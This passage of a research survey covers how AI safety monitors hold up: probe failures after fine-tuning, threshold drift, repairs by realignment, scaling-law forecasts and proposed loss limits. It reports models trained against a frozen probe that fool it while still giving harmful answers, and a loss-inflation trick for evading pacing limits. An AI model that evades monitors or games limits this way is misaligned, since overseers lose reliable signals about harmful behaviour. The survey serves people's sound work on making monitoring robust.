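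More data makes learned features more stable, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of its features matched. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Accurate rebuilding is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same features. The paper also proves that, with unlimited data, two runs must find the same features if they use the same objective and the same kind of data, training reaches the best solution, and there is only one best solution. The features in the plane violate the last condition, and no amount of data would fix that. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features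 levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

The training method also affects how many features recur across runs. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights, which raised the share of features common to three runs on Pythia 70M from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. That share counts only the features still in use, and the penalty had put about nine in ten out of use. They suspect that much of the benefit came from having a smaller list. For a developer who wants a complete list, the greater agreement between runs would come with less coverage.

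A developer who finds one useful feature, keeps that autoencoder and tests the feature as a detector doesn't need another run to find the same feature. But two auditors who search the same model for a deception feature may reach different verdicts because they used different seeds. And if a developer trains one autoencoder before an update and another after it, and finds that 70 percent of the features are new, they can't infer anything about the update from that, because two runs on an unchanged model can differ by that much.

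Linear probes largely avoid this problem because the usual training method has a single best solution for a given set of labelled examples, so the seed makes no difference. A probe can still fail if the model changes after the probe is trained.

### Whether a probe still works after an update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained linear probes on each original model, froze them, and ran them again after updating the model. Duan tested four kinds of probe, six layers and twelve updates, with five probes for each combination. Some updates were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cases.

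Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run. The other seven involved fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Duan had decided in advance to count a fall of 0.05 or more in AUC as a large drop, and to call a probe unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

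After quantization, 1.9 percent of cases showed a large drop, and no probe became unusable. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, 43 percent did, whether the extra weights stayed separate or were merged into the original ones. The figure rose to 54 percent when the model had already been quantized before fine-tuning. With all the fine-tuning methods, about one probe in seven became unusable.

The large number of cases makes the evidence look broader than it is. Folding in the extra weights gives almost the same model, so the cases amount to only eight fine-tuning runs, four on each of two models. The gap between 2 percent and 43 percent is wide enough to be convincing for those two models, but the exact figures may not hold for other models.

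The four kinds of probe fared very differently. The table covers all the updates together, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Large drop | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0.0% |

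Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the table understates the effect of fine-tuning. Even if all 16 were in the personal-information probes, fine-tuning alone would have caused large drops in 82 percent of cases for those probes, compared with at most 12 percent for the refusal probes.

The probes that began with the highest AUC also degraded least. Duan suggests that fine-tuning may displace personal information more easily than harmfulness because personal information is a narrow property close to the surface of the text, while harmfulness is a broad one. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to handle personal information differently. That can't be the whole explanation, since other runs trained the models on refusals and the refusal probes barely degraded.

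Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a more optimistic result with much heavier updates. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models (pretrained only) and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from sources not used to train the probes, AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

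The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos took training prompts from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, and Duan used XSTest for the refusal probes, which held up best of the four. Tsatsos also picked a layer where unsafe prompts stood out well, as a developer would, while Duan's totals include every layer tested. A well-chosen probe for a broad property may survive most updates, but a developer who tested only that probe and expected the same of one for personal information would be badly wrong.

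A probe can work as well after an update as it did before and still make many errors. On the second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

### The same AUC with a different false-positive rate

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks inputs, so it can stay the same when a model update shifts all the scores relative to the probe's threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this by setting each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then replacing the model with a publicly released successor.

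The researchers made 18 comparisons. In one group of nine, nearly all went from a base model to its chat version, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. The other nine were mostly updates between versions of chat models, and the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so these results do not show that updating a chat model affects the false-positive rate less than turning a base model into a chat model does.

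False positives rose the most, from 1.01 percent to 15.12 percent, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. None of the 18 comparisons showed a larger change in AUC, and none would have counted as a failure under Duan's criteria.

In that case the probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79 percent instead of 40, because it was flagging more prompts of every kind. The opposite happened with the next version of the Mistral chat model, where the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74 percent to 37 while AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. This was the only one of the 18 comparisons with so large a drop, and the release changed some of the model's settings as well as its weights, so the result is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

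A simple model reproduces both patterns. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1 percent of them. Suppose the scores of harmful inputs have the same spread but a mean of 2. The probe then catches the 37 percent of harmful inputs that score above 2.33, and its AUC is 0.92.

If an update then raises every score by 1.3, a harmless input needs an original score of only 1.03 to cross the threshold, and 15 percent of harmless inputs score at least that high. The ranking stays the same because every score rises by the same amount. The table also includes two other changes.

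| Effect of the update | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| All scores fall by 1.3 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1.3 | 1% | 5% | 0.69 |

To see which of these failures staff would notice, suppose 100,000 requests arrive each day, 100 of them harmful. Before the update, the probe flags about 1,040 requests a day. If all scores rise, it flags about 15,200, and somebody complains within hours. If all scores fall, it flags about 20. Anyone who checks the daily count would see the drop, but they might think that fewer harmful requests had arrived or that the probe had improved, and an AUC test would seem to confirm that the probe was fine.

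If only the harmful scores fall, the probe misses 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It still flags about 1,000 requests in total, close enough to the usual number that nobody would notice. A test of AUC would reveal this failure, but a test on harmless prompts would not. A developer therefore has to measure both the false-positive rate and the share of harmful inputs caught, at the threshold in use.

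### Why the information survives

When a frozen probe fails after fine-tuning, the model usually still represents the property. In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and they recovered a median of 98 percent of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost. The property was still linearly readable, as the linear representation hypothesis would suggest, but along a different direction.

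This happens because training adjusts all of a network's layers together and leaves the probe out. Suppose training replaces each activation a with Ra, where R is a matrix that can be undone, and the next layer's weights W with WR⁻¹. The next layer then computes

WR⁻¹Ra = Wa

which is what it computed before. The model behaves identically, but a frozen probe with weights w now computes w·Ra instead of w·a. Real networks have less freedom than this, since several later layers use the same activations and would all have to adjust. But ordinary training has no term in its objective that keeps activations where an outside probe expects them. Quantization changes each weight only slightly and aims to keep the model's outputs the same, which Duan thinks is why it mostly leaves probes alone.

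A probe computes a weighted sum, so it ignores any change at right angles to its weights. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, which helps explain how Tsatsos's probes could still work after a turn of up to 35 degrees. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, compared with the 82 to 86 percent they would have kept if the turn had been the only change.

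A small component along the probe's weights can still cause errors if the whole movement is large. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on different kinds of data and measured how far the average harmless prompt moved. It always moved nearly at right angles to the probe's weights, but safety training moved it further, and slightly towards the harmful side. After only 25 steps of training on one safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Shire and Kim present the drift towards the harmful side as a possible explanation, not a proven cause. If they are right, safety updates may disturb developers' probes more than other updates do.

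Further training can make a probe nearly useless without removing the information it reads. In Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto then fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and the old probes worked again in all nine cases. A map limited to rotation recovered about half of the lost performance, so the features had changed in other ways too.

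### Training that pushes against a fixed probe

In all these cases the probe fails by accident. A developer can also train a model to get low scores from a harmfulness probe, hoping to make the model less harmful. Wehner and Fritz (2025) warn in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target, a concern also found in Google DeepMind's safety plan.

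*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that complied with harmful requests, training them to lower a fixed probe's score. The models soon satisfied the probe almost perfectly but went on giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together across the probe's boundary, as in the third row of the table above, because this was easier than changing the behaviour. A new probe could still separate harmful from harmless answers with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.90, about the same as before training.

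The results were better when the researchers updated the probe after every training step. The probe's direction turned by as much as 90 degrees during training, and harmful answers became much rarer. However, the models seldom refused requests. They often reinterpreted a request as something innocent or produced broken text. A similar experiment on lying raised a third model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and that model didn't produce broken text.

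This is evidence against a rule that developers should never train on a probe. A newly trained probe still worked on these models, although the researchers leave open whether one would after much heavier training. The fixed probe was worthless as a monitor in either case, because its low scores showed only that training had lowered them.

### What each repair restores

After an update, a developer can revalidate the probe by testing it again on known examples, which shows whether the probe needs repair. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model gives the false-positive rate without new labels. Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update and layer. It caught 94 percent of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised a false alarm in 11 percent of the others. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2 percent of the cases where the rate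 had changed that much.

Part of the remaining error is sampling noise. One percent of 1,000 stored prompts is ten, and chance commonly moves that count by three either way. The developer also needs a stored set of harmful requests to measure how many the probe catches. Both measurements assume that the stored prompts resemble what users now send.

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model would have to recheck its probes on every customer's version. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by their risk of failure, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. When there is time to recheck only 30 percent of the probes, choosing the ones ranked highest can catch many more failures than choosing by past averages or at random. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

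If the ranking is intact and only the scores have moved, the developer can reset the threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model once and setting the threshold so that 1 percent of them score above it. In the nine comparisons that had shown the most damage, Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to within 2 percent of its target on average. The developer has to have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to set the new threshold.

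Resetting the threshold did not restore detection in the worst Mistral case. The probe caught 40 percent of harmful prompts before the update, 79 percent after it, and 35 percent after the reset. The rise to 79 percent came from flagging almost everything more often. In the simple model above, a reset completely fixes the two failures in which all scores move together. It does nothing when only the scores of harmful prompts fall, because the scores of harmless prompts have not changed and the threshold therefore stays at 2.33.

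When a probe's ranking has become less accurate, realignment may restore it. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Duan tried this on 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and it succeeded in all 111. The personal-information probes originally had an AUC of 0.855, and realignment returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made performance much worse, so the method relied on a real correspondence between the two models.

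Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. This is a modest standard, and it doesn't test whether the old threshold still works. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 updates and checked whether the false-positive rate came within a factor of 1.5 of its target. The rate missed that range in all 27 updates with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations. This may be because a fitted linear map tends to pull its outputs towards the average, which changes the spread of the scores. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore still measure the false-positive rate and expect to reset the threshold.

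Retraining the probe takes the most work, because it needs labelled examples. Beyond those, it requires only that the property be linearly readable somewhere in the new model, so it can be done without the old model or any simple relation between old and new activations. The new probe's scores are on a different scale, so it also needs a new threshold.

Realignment also assumes that each prompt should get the same reading as before. That is reasonable for the probes Duan repaired, which look for properties of the prompt. A request for a pathogen is harmful whichever model receives it. But whether a model is lying is a property of the model, and an update can change it. Suppose an update makes an honest model deceptive on some of the prompts that the developer uses to fit the map. The map would learn to turn the deceptive model's activations on those prompts back into the honest model's, and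 the repaired probe could then give the deceptive model a low score for lying. For a probe of this kind, the developer has to establish how the updated model behaves and relabel the examples.

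## The claim that larger models can be predicted from smaller ones

Some safety measures require decisions about models that do not exist yet, unlike retesting a probe after an update. A legislature has to choose how much computing power brings a model under a law, and a company has to choose how long it can go between tests for dangerous abilities. Both need some idea of what the next models will be able to do. The usual basis for such predictions is a scaling law, a formula researchers fit to results from earlier training runs.

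### What the formula predicts

Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token in a test text. At a loss of 0.9, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41 percent, and at 0.7 about 50 percent.

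The most widely used formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from too few weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little data. A and B set the size of those terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Researchers estimate all five constants from many training runs of different sizes.

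Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power C has to trade weights against data. With the best trade-off, the loss above E falls as a power of C:

L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

If a and b are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15. Ten times as much computing power then removes 29 percent of the loss above E, and a hundred times as much removes about half.

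### From computing power to danger

Forecasting the danger of a planned training run requires three separate assumptions: that computing power predicts loss, that loss predicts ability, and that ability predicts danger. The formula covers only the first.

That link is the best supported, but researchers took years to work it out. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, so early language models had been trained on too little data. A later survey found many scaling laws hard to reproduce, especially those fitted to models with under 100 million weights.

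Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that predictions from small models fail because the models are poorly tuned. Before training, a developer chooses settings such as how much to adjust the weights at each step, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. The researchers fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Large models are less sensitive to the settings. The share of settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 8 percent at 4 million weights to 28 percent at 134 million.

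Some apparent failures of scaling laws were therefore failures to tune small models properly. But the test model was only about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. Forecasting from 34 million weights to a trillion would mean extrapolating by a factor of about 30,000, and the researchers warn that small errors compound in extrapolations of the loss.

The link from ability to danger is the least predictable, because danger also depends on who can use a model and whether staff can tell what it is doing. For example, an ability to find software flaws is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only a few defenders can use. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning. If so, lower loss can increase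 danger both by making a model more able and by making it harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

### How often ability follows a predictable curve

The link from loss to ability has had the most direct test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 standard tasks. For each task, they checked whether scores improved smoothly along a simple curve, such as

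score = p·e^(qL) + r

where L is the loss and p, q and r are constants fitted to that task. Scores did so on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. A jump is the worst of these for safety. If every small model scores at chance on a test of weapons knowledge, the results say nothing about the size at which a model will pass.

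Small changes in method could also change the curve. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, which used some of the same training text. Scores on a test of everyday knowledge rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which set up the test differently. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

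The text the researchers used to measure the loss also mattered. On a test of questions about conversations, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

The 39 percent figure comes from one set of tasks and one set of fairly ordinary experiments, and better methods may raise it. The share could be higher or lower for tests of dangerous abilities. A safety team can check whether scores on its own test have followed a curve so far, but scores stay flat before a jump, so the check can't rule one out.

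One response is to give up predicting each ability and use the loss as the measure of a model. Lourie and colleagues take this approach in their 2026 defence, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data. This held across different sizes, designs and ways of splitting text into tokens. But it doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached yet. When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted "further transformative capabilities" between losses of 0.68 and 0.70 and added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

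The correspondence also applies only to pretraining, and developers now do much more than pretrain. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in his reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

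| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models gained 22 points while their losses stayed within 0.002 of each other. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a much lower score. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. Safety teams mostly want the upper bound, because they need to know the most a model could do.

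### The break in OpenAI's trend

OpenAI's data give the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on the fitting method, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

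Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was milder, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

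One possible cause of the break is that AI systems have started to speed up AI research. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. That would be too late to explain a break in February 2026, though a weaker effect could have begun earlier.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI caught up on delayed work. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Before that, OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved that problem, it could have applied the accumulated research and then used computing power that had grown in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but argues that it should be the default explanation.

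The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI's research moved at a steady pace from February 2024 to November 2026 and only its use in models was delayed, progress would settle back to about 0.06 a year once the backlog ran out. That is the average over the whole period at METR's rates, with the loss falling by 0.044 in the first two years and 0.117 in the last nine months. If AI is causing the speed-up, the rate could stay at 0.156 a year or keep rising.

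The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement, a possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. Figures not adjusted for this could understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line look too flat, but they would not create a sharp fall in 2026. A change in training data could produce such a fall. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the routine choices that improve pretraining, and a model trained on more code would probably predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at everything else.

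### Why capability indexes show no matching break

If loss tracks ability, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls should show up in tests of ability. But neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index from METR shows a break in early 2026. Both had sped up earlier, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024. It links the change to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

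Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. As Techkoll describes it, a model's benchmark score depends on its pretraining loss and on how well it uses extra output, such as long written reasoning. The indexes let models produce as much output as they need, so their scores reflect both factors. The relative contribution of each factor has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

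Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, 12 of those points might have come from better use of output and 3 from pretraining, and in 2026 the proportions might have reversed. The index would rise steadily while the loss showed a sharp break. Gains from one source would have to slow at about the time that gains from the other grew. That could happen if a company moved researchers and computing power back to pretraining, but it would still be something of a coincidence for the total to stay on the same line.

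The indexes may also have missed a real acceleration because their tests no longer distinguish well between the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. So if a developer sees the loss falling faster while the index continues its earlier trend, they can't assume the index is right.

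### What failed and what did not

The data can't show that the break is a failure of a scaling law, because METR's lines plot loss against calendar date, while the formula relates loss to the number of weights and the amount of data. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training computing power on the horizontal axis, and a test of the formula would need that version.

Time trends and scaling laws are related through the growth of computing power. If a company multiplies its training computing power by g every year and changes nothing else, the formula has the loss fall at a rate proportional to

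(L − E) × ln g

For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast from the same starting point, ln g has to be 7.1 times as large, whatever the exponents are. A company that had been doubling its computing power every year would have to multiply it by about 137 every year instead. But if it had been increasing the computing power of its pretraining runs by only 20 percent a year, it would have to multiply that by only about 3.6 a year, which is much more plausible. So if OpenAI's pretraining had been nearly at a standstill, as gw suggests, the formula could have held with the same constants throughout.

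Better training methods would instead change the constants, so that the same number of weights and amount of data give a lower loss. The shape of the law might still hold, but a forecaster using the old constants would predict too high a loss for every new model. The 2026 data clearly overturned the prediction that the loss would keep falling by about 0.02 a year, but that prediction could be made without a scaling law. Even if computing power grew exponentially at a steady rate, the formula would not have predicted the break, because it implies that the loss then falls more and more slowly as it approaches E.

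### Legal thresholds for computing power

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations.

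These thresholds can work even if the formula is inaccurate, but they need a rough relation between computing power and danger that stays roughly constant over time. Better training methods change that relation. If new methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2024 could be matched in 2026 by one that took about 1.1 × 10^24, well under the European threshold. Nothing would signal the failure, because the developer would have counted its operations correctly and would have nothing to report.

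According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had been much higher. A law that applied only above 10^26 would already miss most of that year's Claude models, though a threshold of 10^25 might cover them.

Computing power is still the only trigger that a developer can estimate before training begins. An authority can also check the figure against chips and electricity bills. Computing power works best as an easy way to decide who has to run further tests, with a threshold low enough to allow for better training methods and revised on a regular schedule.

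### Test schedules

A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities at fixed intervals is relying on the rate of progress. Suppose it tests every six months and chose that interval because it judged six months of progress at the old rate to be an acceptable amount of untested change. At 0.022 a year, the loss falls by 0.011 in six months. At 0.156 a year, the same fall takes

0.011 / 0.156 = 0.0705 years

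or about 26 days. If the company keeps its six-month schedule, the loss falls by 0.078 between tests, as much as in three and a half years at the old rate.

The equivalent interval depends on which rate the company expects. With METR's range of four to ten times the old rate, it is 18 to 46 days. If the break came from delayed work and the underlying rate is 0.06 a year, it is about 67 days. All of these are far below six months, so the company can change the schedule without first settling the dispute over causes.

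The company should probably test every new pretrained model before staff start to use it, rather than testing every 26 days. Pretraining loss changes only when the company pretrains a new model, so a test between new models would examine the same pretrained model again. Testing each new one would catch every fall in loss, however quickly the models came. The company also needs to test after substantial further training, because reinforcement learning raised OpenAI's capability score by 22 points without a new fall in loss.

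The example treats equal falls in loss as equally important, which may be wrong. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly at some loss, a fall of 0.011 could matter enormously near that loss and hardly at all elsewhere. The company could allow for this by testing more often than its calculation suggests, but it has no data from which to calculate how much more often.

### Limits on pretraining loss

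Pachocki proposed using loss more directly, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. The urgency depends on how quickly loss falls. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.70, the edge of the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, would take eight years at the old rate and less than fourteen months at the new one.

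The main attraction of a loss limit is that it accounts for better training methods, which a limit on computing power does not. If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the computing power, the limit still applies at that loss. The limit also doesn't depend on forecasting when a model will reach that loss.

The limit depends heavily on the link from loss to ability, and most of Kaplan's objections are about that link. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The limit could then make models riskier at a given level of ability. Companies could also keep improving their training methods and apply all the improvements at once when the limit rose.

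Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would escape such a limit. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and companies facing a limit would presumably put more effort into whatever it didn't cover, making it even less effective.

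Companies also need a common way to measure the loss. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, and the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 1,040 for each model. If the first company splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.61, so a minimum allowed loss of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters instead is an easy fix.

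Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. A subtler model might put 10 percent of its probability on a meaningless token and distribute the other 90 percent normally. This would raise its loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, equivalent to more than eight months of progress at the new rate. Ignoring the meaningless token when using the model would restore its full ability.

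Auditors who could inspect the training code and data would probably notice either trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes made for innocent reasons, such as a new training objective that happens to worsen next-token prediction. They still favour a limit if a reasonable third party runs it, since companies could amend the rule as problems appeared, but they would also restrict research into better training methods. Kaplan would replace the single number with a score for finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

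### A threshold for expected acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that counts both expected and observed acceleration. In its amended S-1 securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

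The evidence for acceleration at Anthropic comes from capability scores, and outsiders disagree about how to interpret it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the growth rate of scores roughly doubled once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to help from AI, since coding agents were not good enough then, so Anthropic's may also be an effect of large-scale reinforcement learning that arrived a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that the data also fit a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which is a smaller acceleration than one continuous bend would suggest.

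A threshold that a company's expectations can trigger relies more on prediction than one that requires observed evidence, but its errors usually do less harm. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic may have taken on precautions earlier than it needed to. If the company had waited to observe a speed-up, and AI turned out to be accelerating progress, the precautions would have come after progress had sped up, with less time to put them in place. However, outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations, and a company under commercial pressure may expect whatever suits it.

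### Choosing what sets off a test

The two recent episodes let us compare four possible triggers for a round of safety tests. From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose while loss barely changed. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell much faster while the indexes stayed on trend.

| Trigger | From GPT-4o to o3 | OpenAI in 2026 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date every six months | Tests on schedule, however large the gain | Up to seven times as much change in loss between tests | A steady rate of progress |
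| Training computing power | May miss the gain if the rule counts only pretraining | Misses gains from better methods | A stable relation between computing power and ability |
| Pretraining loss | Misses the gain | Calls for tests about seven times as often | Loss keeping pace with ability |
| Measured ability | Catches the gain | Calls for tests about as often as before | Tests that measure the right abilities |

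Measured ability is closest to what a safety team cares about, but it is measured after training, and the choice of scale matters. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that tested its models at every doubling of the time horizon would run almost four rounds of tests between 2 and 30 minutes, while ability changed little, and too few after that.

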